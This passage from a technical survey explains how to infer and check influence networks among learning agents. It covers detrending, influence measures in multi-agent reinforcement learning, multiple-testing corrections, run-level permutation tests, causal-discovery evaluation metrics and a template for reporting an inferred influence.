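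Subtracting a smooth curve from each learner's returns removes the trend. Analysing changes from one episode to the next also works, since the trend contributes almost nothing to each change. A third approach is the earlier comparison of agents that never met. Here, pairing A from one training run with B from another leaves only the correlation due to the trend. The table compares learners without contact to a case in which A's luck in an episode also affects B's return with strength 0.5. The variances are the same in both cases.

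| Comparison | No contact | Influence of 0.5 within an episode |
|---|---|---|
| A and B from the same training run | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the trend removed | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B from different training runs | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the second case, the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 also reveals the influence. The noise makes up 0.2 of A's variance, and dividing the gap of 0.1 by 0.2 gives 0.5.

Removing trends has its own risks. A very flexible curve follows the noise and removes part of any real influence, while one that is too stiff leaves slow deviations, such as a period in which both learners happened to improve faster than usual. Two such deviations can coincide by chance. Recording more episodes of the same training run doesn't make the coincidence less likely, and only more training runs can show whether it recurs.

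### Influence on what an agent becomes

An agent can influence another agent's return in the current episode, or what that agent learns. Suppose A and B each learn to navigate their own copy of the same maze, and B also trains on records of A's episodes. A's actions in an episode can't change B's return in that episode. But if A discovers a shortcut, B may learn it from those records after 250 episodes instead of 600.

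Removing the trend would hide this influence, because B's faster improvement is part of the trend. Overriding A's actions in a single episode would also miss it if the experimenter looked only at B's return in that episode. The experimenter has to train B several times with A's records and several times without, then compare the learning curves. B needs time to adapt, as in the previous section's pricing example, where one bot keeps training after another's rule changes.

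Each training run counts as one observation in this experiment, however many episodes it contains. By the formula in the previous section, detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per arm. Existing data can provide weaker evidence. If the runs in which A discovers the shortcut early are also the runs in which B learns it early, A may be the reason, unless something else differed between the runs, such as the settings of the learning algorithm.

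### Grouping learners by correlation in 1999

Correlation alone can be enough to improve a group of learners without revealing who influences whom. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divided agents into groups and gave every member of a group the same reward:

G(all choices) − G(all choices, with the group's own set to zero)

Here G is the total the designer wants to maximise. The reward measures how much the group's choices contribute to that total if all other choices stay the same.

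In their first test, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night's total enjoyment was highest with six visitors. Each agent formed its own group, and the agents reached the best possible result. Rewarding each agent with the total enjoyment of all 168 also worked, but took over 30 times as long when all nights counted equally, because one agent's contribution to that total was hard to detect. Wolpert and his co-authors suggest that groups of one were sufficient because agents influenced one another's choices only through learning. For example, agents could learn from a crowded Friday to avoid later Fridays, but the crowd could not affect their choices for that same night.

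In the second test, each leader had two followers that were forced to choose the same night. Keeping the other choices fixed produces misleading rewards here, because the followers can never go without their leader. Suppose a leader and its followers add 10 to the total on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, while the followers alone would add 9 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday. A leader grouped alone earns 10 − 9 = 1 for Monday and 4 − 0 = 4 for Tuesday, so it learns to choose Tuesday. If all three are in one group, and an absent group adds nothing, they earn 10 for Monday and 4 for Tuesday, so the leader learns to choose Monday.

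The program started with random groups, then calculated how strongly the agents' choices had correlated and put the most correlated agents together in groups of three. In a case designed to be as difficult as possible, regrouping after 500 weeks quickly raised average performance over 50 repetitions from poor to optimal. With randomly generated rewards, the program regrouped the agents after 2,000 weeks, and performance dropped briefly before reaching the optimum.

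The correlations showed which agents were in the same group but not which one led. All three members of a group made identical choices, so the two followers correlated perfectly with each other although neither influenced the other. The method didn't need to identify the leader, because everyone in a group received the same reward. Making one agent choose at random and checking whether the others followed would have revealed the leader.

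The test was also unusually easy for a method based on correlation. Followers copied exactly, and the program was given the group size of three. Two leaders that learned to prefer the same night would also correlate, even if neither influenced the other. If followers copied only some of the time, the two leaders could correlate more strongly with each other than with their own followers, and the program would then form the wrong groups.

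### The most one learner could do to another

In *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024) measure influence by how much one agent could change another's expected future reward. Their method uses a Q function for each agent i, where Q_i(s, a) is that agent's expected future reward, relative to its long-run average, if the agents take the joint action a in state s and then follow their current policies.

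In a given situation, the influence of agent j on agent i is the gap between the best and the worst that j could do to i:

U_ij(s, a) = max Q_i(s, a) − min Q_i(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are taken over j's possible actions, with everyone else's actions fixed. Pieroth and his co-authors call this quantity the impact sample. The state impact measurement is its average over the joint actions that the agents take in one state. The total impact measurement is its average over all states and actions, weighted by how often they occur under the current policies.

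Suppose j can take a coin that belongs to i, and that taking it would reduce i's expected future reward from 4 to 1.5. The impact sample is then 2.5. If such situations make up a tenth of all steps and the impact is 0.2 in the rest, the total impact is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.43. Unlike this average, the state impact shows when j matters most to i.

The agents don't know the true Q functions, so they estimate them while acting and keep a running average of the impact samples. The error in the total impact is at most twice the largest error in the estimated Q function. The running average converges to the impact computed from the estimated Q function if the policies stay fixed, the Q estimates settle and every action keeps some chance of occurring. Pieroth and colleagues also prove that the measurements change continuously with the policies, so a very small policy update changes them only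 slightly.

The method tends to find influence where none exists, because it subtracts a minimum from a maximum and random errors alone can make that difference positive. If j has no influence on i and the estimated Q values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average impact sample is 0.11 when j has two actions and 0.23 when it has five. An estimate above zero is therefore not enough to show influence.

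Experiments showed the same problem. The researchers generated random environments with five agents, five states and two actions per agent, in which they could calculate the true impact, and repeated the test 50 times. The errors fell steadily under fixed policies and more slowly while the agents were learning. Under fixed policies, the final errors were largest in the environments where the fewest agents influenced one another.

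A second experiment had three agents collect coins on a 10 × 10 grid. Every coin was worth 1 to whoever took it, but some thefts also cost the coin's owner 2:

| Agent that takes the coin | Loss for agent 1 if it's the owner | Loss for agent 2 if it's the owner | Loss for agent 3 if it's the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

Averaged over ten repetitions, the estimates matched these rules. Agent 1 had a high estimated impact on everyone, agent 2 mainly on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. Agent 1's estimated impact on agent 2 was much higher when agent 1 stood next to one of agent 2's coins than when it stood next to one of its own. The state estimates varied more between repetitions, so the researchers compared them only with one another. The true impacts in this game are unknown, so the result shows that the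 estimates are plausible, not that they are accurate.

Both measures capture the influence an agent could have, whether or not it exerts it. In the coin example, the impact sample is 2.5 even if j always leaves the coin alone. Both measures are also unsigned, so an agent that can only help may score the same as one that can only harm. Finally, the Q function holds every agent's current policy fixed, so A's impact on B in the maze example is zero, even though A greatly affects what B learns.

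Trained agents rarely take some actions, so the estimates for a trained group may depend on a neural network's predictions about those actions. Adding some random actions, as Ghosh does in the study described in the previous section, would provide the missing data.

### Paying agents to influence each other

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used influence as a training signal in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, giving agents an extra reward for changing what others do. To calculate agent A's reward for influencing agent B, they compared the probabilities of B's next action, given what A did, with the average of those probabilities over the actions A could have taken instead.

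Suppose B turns left with probability 0.9 if A signals and 0.3 if it doesn't, and A signals half the time. On average, B turns left with probability 0.6. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

If A doesn't signal, the same calculation gives 0.27 bits. The average over A's actions, about 0.30 bits, is the mutual information between A's action and B's.

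In three experiments, agents with this reward achieved a higher collective return, and in some cases groups learned nothing without it. In the third experiment, each agent calculated the reward from its own model of the others, so it needed neither a central controller nor access to other agents' rewards. These results show that rewarding influence can help a team learn, but not how much influence the agents would have had without the reward, because the reward encourages the influence it measures. The reward also counts any influence, helpful or not, so an agent can increase its reward by distracting its teammates.

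Later methods changed what counts as influence. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for being in situations where it can affect others, whatever it then does. A robot near another's path has such an opportunity, while a distant one doesn't. The influence of agent j on agent i is

I(s_i′ ; a_j | s_j)

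which is the mutual information between j's action a_j and i's next state s_i′, given j's current state s_j. To calculate it, a learned model predicts what would happen if j chose its action at random, with all actions equally likely. Like the total impact measurement, this captures possible influence.

Du and his co-authors tested the method in tasks where simulated agents chase prey, spread out to different landmarks or line up between two targets. Teams of three to five agents generally earned more with this reward than with the 2018 one. In the one task where the researchers tried drawing j's actions from stored episodes instead of choosing them at random, the teams earned clearly less.

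However, simulating random actions in a model doesn't correct the model's errors. The stored episodes come from different stages of training, so the common trend can still bias the model. Suppose A mostly moves left early in training, when B is still far away, and mostly moves right later, when B has learned to stay close. The model may then predict that moving right brings B closer. Du and colleagues evaluated their method by the teams' rewards, which don't measure whether the estimated influences were correct.

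A measure that covers only the next step misses delayed effects, such as that of opening a door that a teammate uses ten steps later. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the teammates' futures over several steps after an agent's actual action with their futures after an alternative action. It also filters influence by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is for the task than the agent's average action. This directs the extra reward towards useful influence, so blocking a teammate should no longer earn it.

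*MAGIC* improved final performance over leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9% in simple movement tasks and 10.1% in StarCraft battles. These gains are good evidence that *MAGIC* works as a training method, but they don't establish that it measures influence accurately, because even a rough estimate of influence could improve exploration. The results of Du and his co-authors have the same weakness.

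### Using influence to assign credit

When a team of learners shares one reward, each agent's signal is mixed with other agents' successes and failures. Learning only from its own reward gives each agent a clearer signal, but then no agent learns to help others. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, use influence to compromise between the two. Agent j learns from agent i's rewards, but only from the moment j's action could first have affected i, directly or through other agents.

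Suppose an action by agent j, in a team of 20, can affect only two other agents before the episode ends. Agent j then learns from three agents' rewards, including its own. If each agent's reward has independent noise with variance 1, the noise in j's signal at each step has a variance of at most 3 instead of 20. Agent j can ignore the other rewards without losing information, because its action couldn't have affected them. But if the graph omits a real influence, j gets no credit for its effect on agents it reaches only through that influence.

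The agents usually don't know the graph, so the method estimates it by testing whether i's states help predict j's action. One model predicts the action from j's own state, and another also uses i's state before and after the action. If the second model's uncertainty is less than 90% of the first's, the method draws an arrow from j to i. For example, if five actions are equally likely given j's state, the first model's entropy is 2.32 bits, so the second's would have to be below 2.09 bits.

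This works because an action by j that affects i changes i's next state, which makes the action easier to guess. But j's action can also be easier to guess because j was reacting to i. Le and Ta rule this out by assuming that each agent chooses its actions based only on its own state. If j sees i and j's recorded state doesn't include what it saw, the method may draw an arrow from j to i even though i influences j.

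They tested the method in a game where agents collect food, some of which takes several agents to pick up. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results:

| Training algorithm | Own reward only | Shared reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graph did almost as well as one the researchers built from the rules of the game by connecting agents at most two squares apart. This is better evidence than a high score alone that the learned graph is roughly right, although different graphs can lead to similar scores. In a simplified version of StarCraft, the learned graph brought no improvement. Le and Ta point out that the graph reflects only the effects of actions, so it may fail where an agent's position or condition matters more to others than its next action.

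### Adding causal discovery to training

Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025), in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference*, tested whether learners benefit from an explicit causal diagram. Before training, each agent acted at random and ran the PC algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards. During training, it used the resulting diagram to predict each action's reward and excluded the actions with the lowest predictions. If some actions had especially high predictions, it chose only among those.

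The researchers added this step to three training algorithms in three simulated tasks and averaged the results over ten training runs:

| Task | IQL (agents learn separately) | VDN (agents share a reward) | QMIX (agents also share parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reaches its own goal | Better | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Agents circle a target as a group | No gain or worse | Better | Better |
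| Agents let each other pass in a narrow corridor | Worse | Better | Better |

The original algorithms were already close to the best possible score in most cases, so there was little room for improvement. The clearest failure was in the corridor, where separately learning agents have to cooperate most. Briglia and his co-authors speculate that most failures occurred because each agent built its diagram alone while the behaviour of the others kept changing. They say another possible cause is that nobody checked the diagrams for errors before the agents relied on them.

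The diagrams also cannot show which agent influenced which, because each contains only one agent's observations, actions and rewards. Even a diagram that included the other agents would describe only how they behaved when acting at random. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random blocks the way about as often whatever its partner does, while a trained agent may wait for its partner to pass. Repeating the discovery step with policies saved at several stages of training would show whether such influences appear as the agents learn.

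## Checking an inferred network before relying on it

Most methods for inferring influence return some arrows even when no agent in the group affects another. The first check is therefore to estimate how many arrows chance alone would produce. An investigator can then test the method on known influences, see whether the result holds under small changes to the analysis, and check whether the network correctly predicts the outcome of a new experiment.

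### Arrows produced by chance

A group of 20 agents has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. Testing each pair at the usual 5% level gives a false positive for about one in 20 pairs that have no influence, so the inferred network will contain about 19 false links even if no agent influences another.

Trying several delays produces more false arrows. If an investigator tests five delays for each pair and keeps the strongest result, the chance of a false arrow rises to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% per pair when the tests are independent, which gives about 86 false arrows. Kramer, Eden and colleagues (2009), in *Network inference — with confidence — from multivariate time series*, took the largest correlation over 201 delays and compared it with the distribution of a maximum, because the distribution of a single correlation would have made it look far too significant.

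The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/380 ≈ 0.00013. It keeps the chance of even one false arrow below 5%, but it misses many real influences. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false arrows among those reported:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the share q of false arrows that is acceptable, such as 0.05.
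3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and report the first k pairs.

Suppose 20 of the 380 pairs have a real influence. An uncorrected 5% test that detects 80% of them yields 16 real arrows and about 18 false ones. If false-discovery control at 5% yields 16 arrows, each has a p-value of at most 16 × 0.05/380 ≈ 0.0021, and on average fewer than one is false. Detecting as many real influences at this stricter threshold takes more runs.

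*Assessing imbalance in signed brain networks* (2025) recommends the Bonferroni correction when few tests should be significant and a single false positive would be a problem. This applies to an operator who plans to shut down whichever agent is steering the group. The paper also states that false-discovery control works whether or not the tests are independent, but the standard guarantee covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. With 380 tests, dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/380 ≈ 6.5 makes the guarantee hold for any dependence.

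If the question is only whether some agents have more influence than others, one test can replace hundreds. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in outgoing influence comes from the agent rather than from the network or the topic. It then compares the result with 10,000 simulated draws in which agents don't differ.

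### Shuffling whole runs

These corrections assume that each p-value is right. A permutation test calculates p-values from the data by shuffling agent B's records among the runs, so that A from one run meets B from another, and measuring the apparent influence again. After many shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a result at least as strong as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Shuffling has to keep each run intact, because shuffling individual rounds would destroy the link between one round and the next. If two unrelated agents each carry 0.8 of their last outcome into the next round, a test that shuffles rounds finds a significant correlation in about 36% of long records instead of the intended 5%. The false-alarm rate can stay far from its intended level however long the series is, according to *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020). Neuroscientists also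 keep trials whole when they shuffle recordings of two neurons. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) describes this method, called trial shuffling, as a test of independence.

The investigator also has to decide which runs can be shuffled with each other. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that every shuffling scheme makes assumptions about what "no relationship" means. Shuffling across all tasks tests whether the agents' outcomes are related for any reason, including shared task difficulty. Shuffling only among runs of the same task holds difficulty fixed, as in the earlier comparison of agents that never met.

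The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) used 199 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/200 = 0.005. Reporting a single influence among 380 pairs requires a p-value of 0.00013, which takes at least 7,599 shuffles. The data must also allow that many different shuffles. If every task has two runs, there are two ways to pair the two agents' runs on each task, so the log needs at least 13 tasks (2¹³ = 8,192).

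The exposure log provides another check that needs no new data. Suppose the log rules out contact, and therefore direct influence, in 300 of the 380 pairs. A test for direct influence at the 5% level should flag about 15 of these pairs by chance. If it flags 60, either the p-values are wrong or the agents have a shared cause that the analysis did not account for, and the arrows among the other 80 pairs are just as doubtful.

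### Recovering known influences

An investigator can measure how often a method is right by running it on a group whose influences are known. Simulated data are the easiest to produce, but *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, which reports on contests in reconstructing biological networks, describes them as sacrificing realism for a known true network. A compromise is to script an influence between the real agents, for example by making agent 7 adopt agent 3's answer in a random 30% of runs.

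Suppose the true network is A → B → C and a method returns A → B, C → B and A → C. These are the most common scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Structural Hamming distance | 1 extra arrow (A → C) + 0 missing + 1 reversed (C → B) | 2 |
| Directed precision | 1 correct arrow out of 3 inferred | 1/3 |
| Directed recall | 1 correct arrow out of 2 true ones | 1/2 |
| Undirected precision | 2 correct links out of 3 inferred | 2/3 |
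| Undirected recall | 2 correct links out of 2 true ones | 1 |

*Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (2024) defines the structural Hamming distance as this sum of extra, missing and reversed arrows. The undirected scores make the method look much better than it is because they count the reversed arrow as correct. Any network that links all three pairs gets an undirected precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, whichever way its arrows point.

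A recall of 0.9 can mean quite different things because papers define recall differently. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) counts only correctly directed arrows, while *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) also gives credit for "semi-correct" ones.

Comparing the inferred network with random ones shows that the method did no better here than guessing would on average. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by drawing random networks without loops that have as many arrows as the inferred one. With three agents and three arrows, there are six such networks, and their distances from the truth are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Their average distance is 2, the same as the inferred network's.

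The Hamming distance can also be better for a method that finds nothing. Suppose 20 agents have ten real influences, and a method finds eight of them but adds 15 false arrows. The two missed influences and 15 false arrows give it a distance of 17, which is worse than the distance of 10 for an empty network. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) gives the same warning about sparse networks.

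The Hamming distance also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, compare two estimates of a network of five variables. One has an extra arrow and the other a reversed arrow, so both have a Hamming distance of 1. For all 20 pairs of variables, the first estimate correctly predicts how one responds to a change in the other, but the second can be wrong for eight of them. The structural intervention distance counts these wrong predictions.

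In the example of A, B and C, this distance is 2 out of 6. The inferred network wrongly predicts that raising B leaves C unchanged and that raising C changes B. The extra arrow from A to C adds no errors, since A does affect C through B. But a loop-free network that contains all the true arrows always scores a perfect 0, no matter how many false arrows it adds, so it is best to report both distances together with precision and recall, as *CausalArena* (2026) does.

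A low directed score doesn't always mean the method is flawed. From correlations alone, even a perfect method can only narrow the chain down to three equivalent diagrams, and picking one at random gets half of the arrows right on average. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) notes that the best achievable score depends on the size of this equivalence class.

Some methods give each possible link a score instead of a yes or no. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a real link scores higher than an absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *CIA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) recovered communication links among language-model agents from their outputs with an average AUC of 0.87. A method with that AUC can still report many false links when real ones are rare. For example, if 20 of 380 possible links are real, and the scores of real and absent links are normally distributed with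 equal spread, a threshold low enough to include 16 of the real links also includes about 80 absent ones.

A method can also be tested on the public data from *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026). Groups of 16 agents searched a hidden landscape for its highest point over 15 rounds, and each agent saw only the results of three neighbours. Any direct influence the method finds between agents that aren't neighbours is therefore an error, but it may be right to find none between two neighbours, because an agent can ignore what it sees.

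One set of agents in these data chose positions at random and ignored their neighbours, so any influence inferred among them is false. In another set, language-model agents with the default prompt chose the centre of the grid 7,677 times out of 7,680 before any contact, so their agreement could not have come from influencing each other.

In later rounds, these agents moved close to a neighbour's previous position 77% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the random agents. He and colleagues take the low rate among random agents to confirm that the measure captures real imitation. But random agents never climb towards a peak, so the comparison can't rule out that neighbours reached the same peak independently. The researchers used each landscape with all eight networks, so pairing agents from different games on the same landscape could test this.

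### Planted coalitions among learning agents

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, tested whether agents' internal states reveal which agents belong together. They trained 12 agents in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs, and rewarded agents for choosing the same action as their partners. They calculated the mutual information between the hidden states (the activations inside the neural networks) of every two agents. An algorithm split the resulting graph where relatively little mutual information linked the two sides, then split the parts again.

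The first cut left all three groups intact in four of five repetitions, and the later cuts recovered all six pairs in every repetition. When two agents swapped groups during training, the method found the new groups in all five repetitions, even though the rewards had returned to their old level.

As a negative control, 12 other agents each learned separately to imitate a fixed rule, and each group of four shared a rule. Members of a group agreed on 98.4% of actions, although they had never affected one another. Sorting the agents by their actions reproduced the three groups exactly, even though these were not real coalitions. The agents' hidden states, measured while each agent received its own random inputs, showed almost no grouping. They matched the three groups with a score of 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

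However, the two tests differed in the agents' inputs as well as in whether the agents were coupled. In the first, members of a group received the same target as an input, and members of a pair shared a second target. In the control, the researchers gave each agent separate inputs because the false groups reappeared when inputs were shared. No agent saw another's actions in either test. Shared inputs could therefore explain the groups in the first test, and the control was almost certain to pass with separate inputs. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information alone cannot distinguish interaction from common input.

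Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can reveal at most which agents belong together and when membership changes, not who leads a group. This can be enough to choose which agents to examine more closely, which the researchers consider the most plausible use.

### Stability

Resampling shows how much an inferred network depends on the particular runs in the log. The investigator draws whole runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original log, then infers the network again from this sample. This is repeated about 1,000 times. An arrow with a p-value of 0.05 in the original log will pass a test at the 0.05 threshold in about half of the samples. An arrow with a p-value of 0.005 will pass in about 80%, and one with a p-value of 0.0001 in about 97%.

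An arrow in the inferred network that keeps appearing across resamples may still be false, because a shared cause can produce it in every sample. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the agents' starting beliefs were deliberately based on their positions in the network, and resampling the runs would reproduce that correlation every time. The study also used only two random seeds, too few to show how much results vary between repetitions.

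Comparing different delays can expose a shared cause. If A influences B after one round and neither agent carries anything over between rounds, a regression on the last three rounds should find an influence at the first delay and about zero at the other two. And if B's messages can't reach A, even through others, B's past shouldn't help to predict A. The example of slowly changing task easiness in "Using the order of events" would fail this check, since it produced a false influence of 0.21 in each direction.

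Leaving out an agent and inferring the network again tests the method's assumptions. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, argue that a causal result should be stable across subsets of the variables, not only subsets of the data. The networks inferred from different subsets can differ, but there must be a single larger network that could have produced them all. For example, leaving out B should turn the chain A → B → C into A → C.

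In the earlier example, A's direct influence on C cancelled its influence through B, and the PC algorithm wrongly inferred A → B ← C from data on all three agents. Suppose a fourth agent, D, influences only C. If the investigator leaves out A and runs the algorithm on B, C and D, it returns B → C ← D. The arrow between B and C has reversed, so at least one of the algorithm's assumptions must be false. More runs would not resolve the contradiction, because they would only make both results more certain.

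In simulations, networks with more of these contradictions tended to be further from the truth. Faller and colleagues emphasize that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that always links every pair of agents in a fixed order and allows a hidden cause behind each link never produces a contradiction, because it never specifies the size of any influence.

### Predicting a new intervention

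The most convincing check is to predict the result of an intervention that wasn't used to fit the model, which doesn't require knowing the true network. *Causal network models of SARS-CoV-2 expression and aging to identify candidates for drug repurposing* compares three search algorithms this way, testing how well their networks predict the effects of 41 experiments that switched off or overexpressed individual genes.

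In the first section, the scores of a research agent and a writing agent correlated at 0.6, and four structures explained this equally well. Suppose an operator has the researcher write several sets of notes on each topic. The writer receives typical notes in a random half of 400 runs, and notes that scored one standard deviation higher in the other half. The better notes raise the writer's score by 0.1 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.1.

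| Structure | Predicted change in the writer's score | Distance from the observed 0.1, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher affects writer | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Each affects the other equally | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| Writer affects researcher | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shared cause only | 0 | 1.0 |

At the usual 5% level, the result rules out predictions more than 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, so it excludes 0.6 and 0.33 but not 0. The evidence is much weaker against 0.33 than against 0.6. With a standard error of 0.2, the experiment would have excluded only 0.6.

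The result excludes only equal mutual influence. A correlation of 0.6 is still possible if the researcher influences the writer with strength 0.1 and the writer influences the researcher with strength (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53. Distinguishing the last two rows of the table would still take a second experiment that changes the writer.

In a larger group, the new intervention can combine changes that the earlier experiments made one at a time. For the three forecasting agents in "Testing influence by intervention", the estimated network has no direct influence from A to C, so raising A's estimate while holding B's fixed should not change C's. If it does, the network is missing a path from A to C, or the influences aren't additive. Writing down the predictions before the intervention prevents anyone from adjusting the model afterwards to fit the result.

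### Reporting one influence

A report on an inferred influence should let a reader see what the estimate depends on and which decisions it can support. For the research agent and the writing agent, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Influence | Quality of the researcher's notes on the writer's score |
| Estimate | 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation, 95% interval −0.1 to 0.3 |
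| Evidence | 400 independent runs, half with better notes, assigned at random |
| Assumptions | The two sets of notes differ only in quality, and the score measures that quality |
| Structures excluded | One-way influence of 0.6, and equal mutual influence of 0.33 |
| Structures not excluded | Influence from writer to researcher, a shared cause such as an easy topic, or either of these combined with a weak influence from the researcher |
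| Valid for | These two models and prompts, on similar topics |
| Decision it can support | Rejecting an upgrade that raises the researcher's score by one standard deviation, if it would pay for itself only by improving reports by at least 0.4 |
| Decisions it cannot support | Removing the researcher, or upgrading the writer to improve the notes |

If no experiment is possible, the report should also use the sensitivity analysis described earlier to state how strong a shared cause would have to be to explain the whole estimate. Rejecting the upgrade is safe here because even the upper end of the interval, 0.3, is below the required 0.4. The experiment doesn't show whether the researcher can be removed, because it compared typical notes with better ones and never tested what the writer produces without notes.
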